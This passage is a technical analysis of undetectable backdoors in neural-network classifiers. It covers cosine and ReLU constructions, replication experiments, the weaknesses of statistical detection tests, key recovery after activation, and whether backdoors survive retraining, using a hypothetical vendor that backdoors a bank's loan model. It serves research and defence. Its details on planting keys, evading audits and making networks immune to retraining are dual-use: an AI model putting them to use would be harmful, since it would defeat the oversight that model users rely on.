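In the cosine network, planting the backdoor reduced accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, which is within sampling error. If the key had reversed every prediction, accuracy on activated inputs would have fallen to 0.69 per cent. It fell to 6.62 per cent, so the key must have reversed between 92.7 and 94.1 per cent of predictions. The thesis doesn't explain why the rest weren't reversed. One possible cause is a constant term in the output layer, which prevents reversal for inputs whose weighted sum is small. Another is thick layers, since the thesis sets the noise β to a power of the input dimension, and powers of two shrink slowly.

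The experiment can't test the backdoor's secrecy because the network has only two inputs. Each row of weights is therefore a point in the plane, and anyone who plots the rows will see the stripes. The thesis includes such a plot to explain the distribution.

The sampler also has a flaw that would matter in larger networks. Drawing rows until one lands near a half-integer is slow, so van Harskamp draws each row once and slides it along the key direction to the nearest half-integer layer. This puts every row where the trigger needs it, but it changes the variance. The layers are 1/γ apart, so each row moves by a random distance of up to half that gap in either direction. Such moves add

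1/(12γ²)

to the variance along the key. Discarding rows has no such effect, because it thins out the bell curve evenly and leaves the surviving rows in place.

For a key with k = 10 and γ = 2√10, sliding adds a variance of 1/480, or about 0.002, while a correct sampler adds 4 × 10⁻³⁴⁰. At D = 10,000, the covariance test from the earlier section would need about 10⁶⁸³ rows to find the key in correctly drawn weights, but only about two billion in weights drawn by sliding. A network with two billion hidden units is impractically wide, but the number grows only as Dk², so the test runs in polynomial time and the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for the sliding sampler. The backdoor would still work perfectly, so someone who implemented it this way would have no reason to suspect a problem.

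The thesis also builds two backdoors of the digital-signature type for a small language model. One disguises the signature check as a neural network, which raised the running time on a batch of sentences from 0.5 to 3.2 seconds. A client could notice this by timing the model. Planted weights don't add running time, because the planted network performs exactly the same operations as one without a backdoor.

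### Why the ReLU network barely learned

The honest network's accuracy was 54.62 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so the backdoor didn't cause the poor result. Van Harskamp attributes it to the method and calls the model "borderline unusable in practice". The thesis doesn't give the circle's position, which is needed to judge whether that assessment is fair.

The ReLU network's average output is about 0.40 times the length of the input, so its threshold is in effect a limit on distance from the origin, which is the correct rule for a circle centred there. The only error comes from having finitely many hidden units, which makes the boundary slightly bumpy. With 1,000 units, its radius varies by about 4.6 per cent with direction. If the points are spread evenly and half of them lie inside the circle, the network should classify about 96 per cent of them correctly with 1,000 units and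 about 88 per cent with 100.

The method fails if the circle is elsewhere. For example, if the points fill a square with one corner at the origin, and the circle is centred in the square and covers half of it, the best threshold on length classifies only about 60 per cent of the points correctly.

A labelling mistake could also produce the reported figure. The network can only give the positive answer to inputs far from the origin. If the circle is centred on the origin and the code labels its inside as positive, no threshold does better than giving every point the same answer, and the accuracy equals the share of the larger class. So the low score could reflect an unsuitable task or an error in the code, and it isn't good evidence that the method can't separate points by length.

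The other two ReLU figures are no more informative, because accuracy is the wrong measure for this backdoor. The key can only push inputs towards the positive answer. If it succeeded on every input, accuracy would equal the share of inputs whose correct answer is positive, or about half for balanced classes. A useful experiment would count how many negative predictions turn positive and compare that with an honest network given the same inputs. Random noise lowered accuracy slightly more than the key did, which fits the previous section's calculation that most of the key's effect came from lengthening the input.

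A two-dimensional ReLU network is too small to hide the key. The construction needs k below √D, which is about 1.4 here, so the key has one nonzero coordinate and the auditor has only two columns to check.

### Sixty-four inputs and a ten-coordinate key

Collins and colleagues used only numpy and scipy. Their main test network had D = 64 inputs, a key with k = 10 nonzero coordinates, and m = 1,200 hidden units, and they trained the output layer on 6,000 examples. The planted network classified 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 per cent for an honest one. The key changed 86.9 per cent of the planted network's predictions. A random false key changed 48.9 per cent, as expected for a shift that moves inputs far outside the range where the network's features are related.

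The theorem guarantees a reversal on every input with a sufficient margin, but the key changed only 86.9 per cent of predictions. Collins and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the tolerance, the maximum distance from a half-integer at which their program accepts a row. The program sets the tolerance to k^(−b), where b is the smallest whole number that meets a condition on the failure rate. In their runs b was always 1, which gives a tolerance of 0.1 for k = 10. When they required b = 3, the tolerance fell to 0.001 and the key changed 99.8 per cent of predictions.

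They explain the improvement with the worst-case bound from the proof, √m · k^(−b), which was 3.46 at the original setting and therefore guaranteed nothing. The average-case estimate from the section on the cosine proof does better, since it predicts the actual rates. The original sampler spreads the deviations almost evenly between −1/k and 1/k. The correlation between a feature's values before and after activation is then −ρ, where

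ρ = sin(2π/k)/(2π/k).

If the network's scores follow a roughly Gaussian distribution around zero, the key should change a fraction 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of predictions. Collins and colleagues measured flip rates for ten combinations of D, k and m, which allows a comparison:

| k | Tolerance 1/k | Predicted flip rate | Measured flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.843, 0.857, 0.865, 0.963 |
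| 20 | 0.05 | 0.942 | 0.921, 0.930 |
| 24 | 0.042 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.964 | 0.945 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.971 | 0.963 |

Nine of the ten measurements fall between one and four points below the prediction. The exception, 0.963 at k = 10, comes from the widest network, with 2,400 hidden units. This result runs contrary to the trend in the worst-case bound, which gets weaker as the network gets wider. Repeated runs of the main network with the same settings gave 0.869, 0.843 and 0.828, so differences of a few points between single runs are weak evidence of a real difference.

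The formula also suggests that the sampler contributed as much to the shortfall as the choice of b. Collins and colleagues wrote two samplers. The default sampler draws rows and discards those outside the tolerance, and the deviations of the rows it keeps fill the whole permitted range. The exact sampler, described earlier, produces deviations with a standard deviation of only β, which was 0.01 at the original setting. At that noise level, the formula predicts a 98 per cent flip rate even with b = 1. They didn't report this combination, but they measured a flip rate of 99.9 per cent using the exact sampler with b = 3.

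The exact sampler is also much faster because it keeps every row it draws. The default sampler keeps about one row in five at the original setting, but only about one in 16,000 at b = 3 and k = 32, where 1,200 hidden units require about 20 million attempts. With the exact sampler, the flip rate was at least 99.9 per cent for every combination in the table.

These experiments show that the trigger works at small sizes, that planting it leaves accuracy intact, and that a competent Python programmer can plant it without cryptographic software. But the classifier with 68.8 per cent accuracy was weak and the circle task was easy, so neither project shows the backdoor in a network that performs a useful task with many inputs. Neither project compared the key with the best attack available to someone without it, although *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* ranks the cosine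 key below such attacks.

### Six tests that could not have failed

Collins and colleagues then compared planted and honest networks using three tests on the weights and three on the outputs. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as a detection, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference.

| Test | What it examines | Result |
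|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Largest gap between the distribution of the weights and a Gaussian | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | How closely the sorted weights match those of a Gaussian sample | p = 0.178 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | Eigenvalues of the weights' covariance above the range for pure noise | None |
| Scores | Distribution of the network's scores on held-out inputs | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | Share of inputs in each predicted class | p = 0.737 |
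| Margin shape | Distribution of margins after standardising each network | p = 0.306 |

None of the tests detected the backdoor, at this setting or with the tighter tolerance. A calculation could have predicted this for the weight tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Shapiro–Wilk tests treat the weights as a list of separate numbers. A single weight in a planted row is Gaussian except for a ripple that remains after averaging over all the other weights in the row. For a typical key coordinate of size 2, the height of that ripple relative to the bell curve is about

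2 · exp(−2π²(γ² − 2²)) = 2 · exp(−2π² · 36),

or roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸. The main network has 76,800 first-layer weights. A list with that many numbers reveals discrepancies of around one part in 300.

The eigenvalue test covers directions that mix several inputs, but it can detect only extra variance. With D = 64 and m = 1,200, the extra variance has to exceed √(D/m) = 0.23 before an eigenvalue stands out from the noise, and the planted weights have almost none. The output tests use ordinary held-out inputs, on which a planted network should behave like an honest one. To see the reversal, an auditor would have to submit pairs of inputs that differ by the key.

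The layers are visible only in the fractional parts of the rows' projections onto the secret direction, and none of the six tests searches for such a direction. The lattice methods described earlier are the natural candidates for a real attack. This network is a good target because there are only about 1.5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose ten coordinates out of 64, around a hundredth of the number at D = 100, where a search already looked feasible.

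Collins and colleagues recognised that a test can pass because it is too weak. To rule this out, they ran the same tests on two independently drawn honest networks and again found no differences. But this control measures only how often the tests raise a false alarm. Measuring their power requires a network with a known flaw. A key of length 0.5 would have been a good choice, because the covariance test finds such a key given enough rows. This key raises the variance along its direction by 0.14, less than the 0.23 that the eigenvalue test needs at this width, so the tests would probably have passed that network too.

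More tests of the same kind would not help much, because no number of failed attempts to detect the backdoor can establish undetectability. An experiment can refute it by finding an efficient detection algorithm. Collins and colleagues partly acknowledge this limit, saying that they chose their sizes for computational convenience and that nothing in the results makes those sizes cryptographically meaningful. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that the construction "empirically satisfies both white-box and black-box indistinguishability criteria".

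### Is a less sparse key easier to find?

Collins and colleagues also used the ten combinations of D, k and m to test whether the backdoor becomes easier to detect as k grows relative to D. They expected that it would, because a less sparse secret is "an easier statistical target". They varied k/D from 0.078 to 0.5 and found no trend in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov results. They took this as evidence that the weights stay hidden even at the highest ratios, where detection should be easiest.

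The key's secrecy depends on CLWE in k dimensions, not D, so a larger k makes the guarantee stronger. *GPM* (Sun and He, 2025) uses the same distribution to backdoor differential privacy, in which a program adds random noise to statistics about a database to protect the people in it. The backdoor replaces Gaussian noise with pancake noise, so that someone who knows the secret direction can remove part of the protection. The construction has no padding, and the number of dimensions is the security parameter, the quantity that has to grow for an auditor's advantage to become negligible. Sun and He plot the distribution in two dimensions, where the stripes are obvious, and assume that it is hard to recognise only in higher dimensions.

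Searching for the key's coordinates also gets harder as their number increases over the range Collins and colleagues tested. With D = 64, there are 7.6 million sets of five coordinates and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ sets of 32. The sparse PCA problem behind the ReLU network doesn't support their intuition either, because spreading a spike of fixed strength over more coordinates reduces each column's excess variance.

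If any of the networks were easy to break, it would therefore be the one with k = 5. The lack of a trend is not evidence either way, because the tests could not detect the backdoor at either end of the range. The comparison also mixes several effects, since key length and layer thickness both change with k, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance shrinks as the number of weights grows, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

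### Measurements in larger networks

Experiments at more realistic sizes exist only for related constructions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* includes a proof of concept using a network with a fixed Gaussian first layer, trained on small pictures of clothing. Its key has the opposite effect to the cosine key. Adding it to a picture of a boot changes the picture considerably, but changes the network's output less than substituting another randomly chosen boot would.

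Two papers from May 2026 adapt the variance spike of the ReLU construction to trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* plants the spike near the end of the network, along a direction that separates two classes, and then computes a faint pattern that pushes images along that direction. Across 16 pairs of classes, the pattern moved between 85 and 100 per cent of images into the intended class. The paper also tests the same pattern on the network before planting the spike, a control that the two cosine projects lack. For one pair of blood-cell types in a vision transformer, planting the spike raised the success rate from 0 to 89 per cent, so the attack depended on it. For a pair of tissue types, the rate rose only from 96 to 100 per cent, because the pattern was an ordinary adversarial example that hardly needed a backdoor.

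*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* tests nine combinations of network and image collection, and the backdoor's average success rate ranges from 61 to 99.6 per cent. It compares each backdoored network with a reference copy that has Gaussian noise in its weights but no spike, and applies three published detectors to both. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12. With only ten networks of each kind per combination, random guessing could easily produce an advantage that large. One detector, FeatureRE, flagged either every network or none in eight of the nine combinations. None of the three is designed to find a sparse spike in the weights.

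A much simpler test, which measures accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't use the weights, would have done better. For a ResNet-18 network trained on traffic signs, the reference copies averaged 94.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the backdoored networks averaged 87.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If these accuracies are roughly normally distributed, flagging every network below 93 per cent would catch about 95 per cent of the backdoored networks and almost no reference copies, an advantage of around 0.95.

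Under the paper's theorem, no efficient test should keep a constant advantage in distinguishing these two kinds of network as they grow. At the sizes and spike strengths in the experiment, the accuracy test achieves nearly the maximum advantage. A customer who has never seen the original network might not know that 94 per cent was attainable, but the formal definition does not limit the tester in this way. The vision transformers come much closer to meeting the definition. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the backdoored transformers averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy and the reference copies 97.5, and the trigger still worked on 99.6 per cent of images.

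## What an auditor with every weight can and cannot learn

The tests that Collins and colleagues ran on planted weights were too weak to find anything. The undetectability theorem also covers much stronger tests, including ones nobody has invented yet, because its proof doesn't depend on how a test works.

### Turning a detector into a lattice algorithm

In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published spectral signatures, a method for finding training examples that an attacker has poisoned. For each class, the auditor collects the hidden-layer outputs for that class's training examples and finds the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned examples tend to lie unusually far along that direction. An auditor could use this to test a whole network, flagging it whenever the most extreme examples lie beyond some limit.

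Suppose this test flagged 60 per cent of planted cosine networks and 50 per cent of honest ones. Someone could then use it to recognise Gaussian pancakes:

1. Take m vectors of unknown origin, which are either all Gaussian or all pancake samples with the same secret key.
2. Use them as the first layer of a network. Draw the phases, collect training examples, and fit the output layer as the client specified.
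3. Run the spectral test on the finished network and its training examples.
4. Guess "pancakes" if the test flags the network and "Gaussian" if it doesn't.

If the vectors are Gaussian, step 2 is the honest training algorithm. If they are pancakes, step 2 produces exactly what Snoogle would have, because Snoogle uses the key only to draw the rows. The guesses therefore have the spectral test's advantage of 0.1. The chain of reductions described earlier turns that advantage into a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, so if no such algorithm exists, the spectral test can't have this advantage.

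The same four steps work for any polynomial-time program, including a neural network trained on a million labelled examples of planted and honest networks, or a detector that an AI system discovers next year. Collins and colleagues list adaptive queries, in which each question depends on the previous answers, as a more demanding test for future work. The theorem already covers them, since an auditor with the weights can run any query. For ReLU networks, the same steps would turn a detector into a solver for the sparse PCA problem, subject to the limits on θ and on the advantage described earlier.

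Step 2 also assumes that the lattice problems stay hard even for algorithms that come with stored data. This is a small extra assumption, and cryptographers often make it anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues let the program draw fresh examples from the data distribution, but no program can generate real loan applicants. In practice, it would need a stored training set.

### Why the training data adds nothing

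Snoogle does not change the training data, so the data is independent of the key and has the same distribution whether or not the weights are planted. The phases are also independent of the key, and a public procedure computes the output weights from the data, the phases and the first layer. An auditor who had only the first-layer rows could therefore generate everything else. This means the rows contain all the evidence about whether the network is planted, even for an auditor with unlimited time.

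For spectral signatures, the failure is also visible in the network's kernel. The planted rows give two inputs an average similarity of

K(x, x') − ρ · K(x + s, x') − ρ · K(x − s, x') + …,

where K is the honest Gaussian kernel and ρ = exp(−2π²β²) is close to 1. The omitted terms involve larger multiples of the key. So the planted kernel is the honest one plus shifted copies, or echoes, at multiples of the key. The nearest two are negative and almost as strong as the original. Spectral signatures depend on the similarities between training examples, and an echo affects these only when two examples differ by almost exactly the key. If their difference misses the key by a distance of 1, the echo is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The sampling error in a network with a million hidden units is about 0.001. A random key will essentially never match the difference between two real loan applications that closely.

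### Limits of the guarantee

#### It is an average over random keys

The theorem assumes that Snoogle draws the key at random, and it allows for a few weak keys, such as one with nearly all its length in a single coordinate. Snoogle might prefer to choose a key that alters only the fields applicants control, because they can change the amount they request but not their age.

Snoogle can choose which k coordinates the key changes, because the proof doesn't rely on their positions being secret, but it can't safely choose the sizes of the changes. If it raised or lowered each of ten known fields by exactly 2, an auditor who guessed this rule would have only 1,024 keys to check. A uniformly random direction is safest, because any test that works on random keys can be made to work on every other key. The auditor randomly rotates the k active coordinates of every row, which keeps Gaussian rows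 Gaussian and turns any fixed key into a random one.

#### It covers only polynomial-time tests

An auditor with unlimited time could find the key by trying candidates. For each candidate c, the auditor averages cos(2π⟨g, c⟩) over all the rows. In an honest network, this average is zero apart from sampling error. In a planted network with thin layers, it is about −exp(−2π²r²), where r is the distance between the candidate and the key. With a million hidden units, the standard error is 0.0007:

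| Distance r from the key | Average over the rows | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1,400 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 | 640 |
| 0.4 | −0.04 | 60 |
| 0.5 | −0.007 | 10 |
| 0.6 | −0.0008 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.000000003 | 0.000004 |

A candidate gives a clear signal within 0.4 of the key and none at a distance of 1. At D = 10,000 and k = 10, the key has length 6.3, and covering the possible keys at a spacing of 0.4 takes very roughly 10⁴⁴ candidates. Chance alone would produce deviations of only about 14 standard errors among that many candidates, so the auditor could still recognise the right one. The lattice attack described earlier is much faster when k is this small, but exhaustive search works for any k.

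*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes a construction in which an auditor would learn very little even from an exhaustive search. The first layer has m hidden units and D inputs, with m smaller than D. The key is a list of D entries, each 1 or −1, that barely changes what any hidden unit receives. With D = 10,000 and m = 500, the change is at most about 0.0001, up to a constant factor, whereas a random list of 1s and −1s would change it by about 100. Honest first layers of this shape almost always have such keys too, so an auditor who found one could not conclude that the network was backdoored.

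Ignoring logarithmic factors, no auditor's advantage against that construction can exceed about √(m/D), which is 0.22 here. The paper also gives an efficient test that comes close to this limit, so the guarantee against auditors with ordinary computing power is weaker than the cosine theorem's, under which their advantage is negligible. The guarantee also doesn't apply to cosine networks, which normally have more hidden units than inputs.

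#### It compares the network with one honest distribution

The cosine theorem compares planted rows with rows that are exactly Gaussian. If Snoogle's sampler is slightly wrong, as van Harskamp's was, the theorem does not apply.

For pre-trained classifiers, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* argues that a sound detector must accept its noisy reference copies because, under a condition on the margin, they give every input the same label as the original does. A customer with a copy of the original weights could ignore that rule and reject every model with added noise, both backdoored and harmless. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which only concerns telling the backdoored models from the harmless copies.

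#### It is asymptotic

Goldwasser and colleagues measure security by a parameter n, and they note that in practice the input must have more than n dimensions. In the cosine network, the security parameter is k. A bank whose applications have 10,000 fields therefore can't tell from the number of fields how long an audit would take.

### Certifying robustness

A bank might stop looking for the backdoor and ask instead for proof that no small change to an application can reverse the decision. A program that issues such proofs also serves as a test for backdoors, so the theorem limits what it can do.

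Suppose an efficient program certifies a network only if no input has an adversarial example within a given distance, which is at least the length of the key. The program cannot certify any planted network. Since planted and honest networks are indistinguishable, it must also fail to certify all but a negligible fraction of honest ones, even if they are perfectly robust. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the same reasoning would apply to any robust training algorithm for which someone can find an undetectable backdoor.

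This result is interesting only if honest networks can be robust at the distance in question, because a reliable program should refuse any that aren't. A short calculation shows that neither random hidden layers nor training methods designed for robustness can make an honest cosine network robust over the length of the key. Goldwasser and colleagues do point to some evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial attacks, and their theorem allows the client to use such training methods on the output layer.

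Add Gaussian noise to an input so that it moves a total distance of about r, spread evenly over all D coordinates. Averaging over the noise multiplies each cosine feature by about

exp(−2π²r²),

which is 3 × 10⁻⁹ at r = 1. A network with a million hidden units and output weights of length 1 can't have a score above 1,000, so its average score over the noise is practically zero. The average squared score, however, is about ½, so typical scores are about 0.7 in size. Scores of that size can average to zero only if some are positive and others negative. Every input therefore has inputs of the opposite class within a distance of about 1.

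This is true for any output weights of length 1, however carefully the client trains them. A change of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates is enough. If no small group of units dominates, a random change of that size reverses the decision about half the time. The key has length 6.3 at k = 10 and 20 at k = 100.

A shorter key wouldn't help, because γ² has to grow faster than log D for the key to stay hidden. Counting only changes to a few coordinates wouldn't help either, because random changes as long as the key have the same effect when made in any ten coordinates. A constant term in the output layer may protect one class from random changes, but it makes the other class easier to attack. The corollary is therefore logically correct but empty for cosine networks. It is also empty for the published ReLU network, where anyone can get a rejected input approved by making it longer.

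A bank can still certify that much smaller changes won't alter an input's class. When an input to a cosine network moves, its score changes by at most the distance moved times 2π times the largest singular value of the first-layer weight matrix. For D = 10,000 and a million hidden units, that singular value is about 1,100, so an input with a score of 9 keeps its class for any change shorter than 0.0013. The bank can compute this bound, and the bound is correct, whether or not the network has a planted backdoor. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the key is nearly 5,000 times longer than 0.0013.

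The corollary is stronger against an auditor who can only query the network. The digital-signature backdoor works with any classifier, including a robust one, and activating it changes at most one more input coordinate than the signature has bits. If some training algorithm produces networks that are robust to changes of that size, no efficient program can certify their robustness from queries alone. An auditor with the weights could still look for the signature check.

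### What one activated input reveals

The theorem assumes that the auditor has never seen the backdoor in use. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing activated inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Their formal definition compares an attacker who can request activated versions of chosen inputs with one who has only the network. The signature backdoor meets this definition because each activated input contains a signature for that input alone, but the cosine and ReLU backdoors don't meet it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training algorithm can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

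A customer of Snoogle's "profile-cleaning" service can recover the key by subtracting the original application from the cleaned one. The customer can then sell the service to others or report Snoogle to the bank, which can confirm the key by checking that every ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a half-integer.

For the ReLU network, the difference is λv. The bank divides it by its length and computes the variance of the rows in that direction. With θ = 0.05 and a million hidden units, the variance is 1.05 with a standard error of about 0.0014, so it exceeds 1 by about 35 standard errors.

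The bank may not need the original application. A useful cosine network must have been trained on examples similar to the inputs it will classify, usually within a few tenths of them. If the bank receives the activated input x + s and has a training example at a distance of 0.2 from x, subtracting that example from the activated input gives a vector within 0.2 of the key. According to the table above, the cosines for this vector average −0.45, while those for an unrelated vector would average within a few thousandths of zero. The bank can then find the key by adjusting the vector step by step to make the average more negative.

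So a bank that kept its applications could compare each one with every training example and look for strongly negative similarities between their hidden-layer outputs. In an honest network, these are never far below zero because the Gaussian kernel is always positive. The training data is useless for detecting a backdoor before anyone has activated it, but after the first use it may be enough to recover the key. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the four-step program above couldn't produce an activated input without the key.

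Collins and colleagues warn that repeated use might also leave a pattern in input logs, because activation always adds the same vector. They don't analyse how visible the pattern would be. Suppose a log contains 100,000 applications, of which 1 per cent are activated, and each coordinate normally has a standard deviation of 1. A key coordinate of size 2 shifts the average of its column by 0.02, which is about six standard errors. Someone who knew the normal averages could spot such columns without the network's weights.

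Snoogle could make the pattern less regular by planting several perpendicular keys. Adding any odd number of them reverses the prediction, because an odd number of half-integers sums to a half-integer. Twenty keys would give 524,288 such combinations, although combining keys makes the change longer. The comparison with the training data would still work, since each combination has its own negative echo in the kernel.

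### Judging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, took Goldwasser and colleagues' result as a reason to study a different task. Their defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor.

Backdoor detection can be defined as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker changes the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must tell which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it in advance might start with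 a function that already had a backdoor and remove it. The two cases could then look exactly the same.

Christiano and colleagues show that the success of a defender with unlimited time depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the function class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension. The defence repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, then takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input in question. If ε is small, most samples contain no altered answers, so the vote usually gives the original function's answer. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defence exists.

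This doesn't give a usable guarantee for Snoogle's network. Linear separators on m fixed features have VC dimension m, so with a million hidden units, ε would have to be far below one in a million. Even then, the honest and planted networks would need to have the same first layer, which Snoogle changes.

In another respect, the bank has an easier task than the defender in the game. In the game, the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so it doesn't look unusual. An activated input to a cosine network is about 40 length scales from the original at k = 10, and a random key is very unlikely to move it close to other training examples. The bank could send every application without a near neighbour in the training data to a human reviewer. This would also catch honest applicants with unusual circumstances, but the bank could then separate them from activated inputs by looking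 for strongly negative similarities.

Some functions can't be defended efficiently even when the defender sees both the program and the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues prove this for general Boolean circuits of polynomial size, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that if two programs behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, reverses its answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the result. The defender can't tell that the answer is wrong because the correct one would look just as random.

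That defence fails only because the defender doesn't know how the attacker built the circuit. Christiano and colleagues point out that anyone with the circuit's original secret key could calculate the correct answer and identify the trigger easily. They suggest that access to the whole training process might make other hidden backdoors detectable. For a random-feature network, the useful part of that process would be a record of how Snoogle drew the first-layer weights.

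## How the result depends on the training algorithm and the source of randomness

Snoogle cheats only when it draws the first-layer weights, so a record of that draw would be useful. This means Snoogle needs to tamper with very little, but the theorem applies only to algorithms that start by drawing these weights from a Gaussian and never change them.

### What the client may choose

The backdoor in a cosine network works whatever data the client chooses and however the client fits the output layer, even with a certifiably robust method, as long as inputs have the margin the proof requires. The bank could keep its loan records private, take only the first layer from Snoogle, and fit the output weights itself, and adding s to an application would still reverse the decision. The same key would keep working even if the bank refitted the output weights every month on new applications.

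Goldwasser and colleagues note that the network could also return a number between −1 and 1, instead of a class, by passing the score through a smooth S-shaped function. If that function is symmetric about zero, the key turns an output of 0.8 into roughly −0.8.

The ReLU construction leaves the client much less freedom in how it trains the output layer. Its key raises the average output of the hidden units, which raises the score only if the output layer gives those units positive weights. An ordinary linear classifier has both positive and negative weights. If these weights sum to about zero and are unrelated to v, the effects of the increases on the score cancel and the key favours neither class.

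The first-layer weights must be Gaussian, but their scale can vary. If the client wants the weights for one field to be twice as large as usual, Snoogle doubles that column of the planted rows and halves the key's entry for the field, so ⟨g, s⟩ stays the same. Rahimi and Recht's method also works for the Laplacian kernel, but the weights must then come from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than the Gaussian. The theorem doesn't cover such weights because CLWE concerns Gaussian vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues speculate that their approach would work with other distributions and activation functions, but someone would first have to find a substitute distribution that cannot be efficiently distinguished from the original and that comes with a secret way to control the features.

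### Why the honest distribution has to be known

The proof must show that backdoored networks are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones, which requires knowing the distribution from which honest training draws its random weights. It must also show that the backdoor key still works after training, and it relies on the first layer staying frozen because the backdoor is planted in that layer's weights.

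The four-step program in the previous section works only because the honest algorithm uses Gaussian vectors as its first layer, so when the program receives Gaussian vectors, it builds exactly an honest network.

Suppose Snoogle takes a network that someone else has finished training and alters its weights. There is no Gaussian draw to replace, and nobody can write down the distribution of the unaltered weights. The program therefore cannot turn samples from a known hard problem into honest and altered networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* suggests that a proof for such networks would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which is an open problem.

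The secrecy argument extends more easily to networks that start from Gaussian weights and then train every layer. Their final weights follow no known distribution, but their starting weights do, which is enough for secrecy. Snoogle can plant the backdoor in the starting weights and then train honestly. The four-step program still works if it uses the unknown vectors as starting weights and runs the same training. The argument therefore covers any efficient training procedure that begins with a Gaussian draw. However, the backdoor key may no longer work after training.

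### Training the first layer after planting

Suppose training moves a weight row from g to g + Δ. Its product with the key changes by ⟨Δ, s⟩, which is γ times the movement along the key's direction. By the cos(2πδ) rule, a unit's reversal is gone once this product is a quarter away from a half-integer. That takes a drift of

1/(4γ) = 1/(8√k),

or about 0.04 at k = 10. After twice that drift, the key would have no effect on the unit.

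Most of a row's movement may miss the key's direction, because the row has D dimensions in which to move. If it moves by a fraction f of its own length in a direction unrelated to the key, the drift along the key is typically about f. The average correlation between a feature's values before and after activation is then −ρ, where

ρ = exp(−8π²kf²).

The formula that predicted Collins and colleagues' measurements turns ρ into a flip rate. The table assumes that the products were exact half-integers before training:

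| Movement of each row, as a share of its length | Flip rate at k = 10 | Flip rate at k = 100 | Flip rate at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1% | 88% | 65% | 50% |
| 4% | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A random vector of the same length also flips about 50 per cent of predictions, so a key with that flip rate gives no advantage. Smaller changes are enough to disable longer keys. At k = 1,000, a size that might be secure in practice, moving every row by 1 per cent of its length disables the key.

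These figures show that the key is fragile, but not that gradient descent would move the rows this far. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether either of their white-box backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent. That probably depends on the data and the network's width.

The data matter because gradient descent changes a row g only by adding multiples of the training inputs. (The derivative of cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)) with respect to g is a multiple of x.) If every training input is zero in the coordinates that the key uses, ⟨g, s⟩ never changes during training. Snoogle could therefore put the key on fields that are always blank. The network would remain undetectable, because the secrecy proof doesn't require the key's positions to be secret. But the bank could easily notice an application that filled in hundreds of fields that nobody else uses, or it could drop those fields before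 training.

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. A total shrinkage of 4 per cent would spoil the half-integers at k = 10. Someone who knew the amount could restore them by dividing the key by 0.96, since every row shrinks by the same factor.

Width matters because a wide network can change its scores with very small movements in each row. Suppose there are 100,000 unrelated training inputs of length 1, and training has to shift each score by 1, enough to overturn most predictions. To first order, the least movement that achieves this is about

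0.23 · √(100,000/m)

per row. With D = 10,000, a row has length 100. In a network with a million hidden units, each row then needs to move by only 0.07 per cent of its length, after which the key would still flip about 99 per cent of predictions at k = 10 and 91 per cent at k = 1,000. With 1,000 hidden units, the movement is 2.3 per cent, and the flip rate at k = 10 falls to about 73 per cent. Real training runs can move the weights much further than this minimum, so only an experiment could tell how long a key lasts.

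The ReLU key is less sensitive to such movements because it depends on the variance of the rows along v, not their exact values. Random drift along v adds to that variance. But if training also gives the output layer negative weights, the key can fail for the reason given earlier.

### Three copies and a vote

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors persist through further training. Most natural versions of their digital-signature backdoor do, because the signature check fails on every ordinary input. The part of the network that performs the check then has no effect on the output, so gradient descent does not change it.

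"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also shows how to make any network immune to gradient descent. The new network runs three identical copies of the original on the same input and outputs the majority answer. Changing one weight in a copy affects only that copy, which the other two outvote. Small changes to the unit that takes the majority don't affect the output either. That unit compares the sum of the three answers with 3/2, but since the copies always agree, any threshold between 0 and 3 would give the same result. Every derivative of the output with respect to a weight is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged, whatever the data or loss function. The conversion takes time proportional to the network's size, roughly triples that size, and adds one layer.

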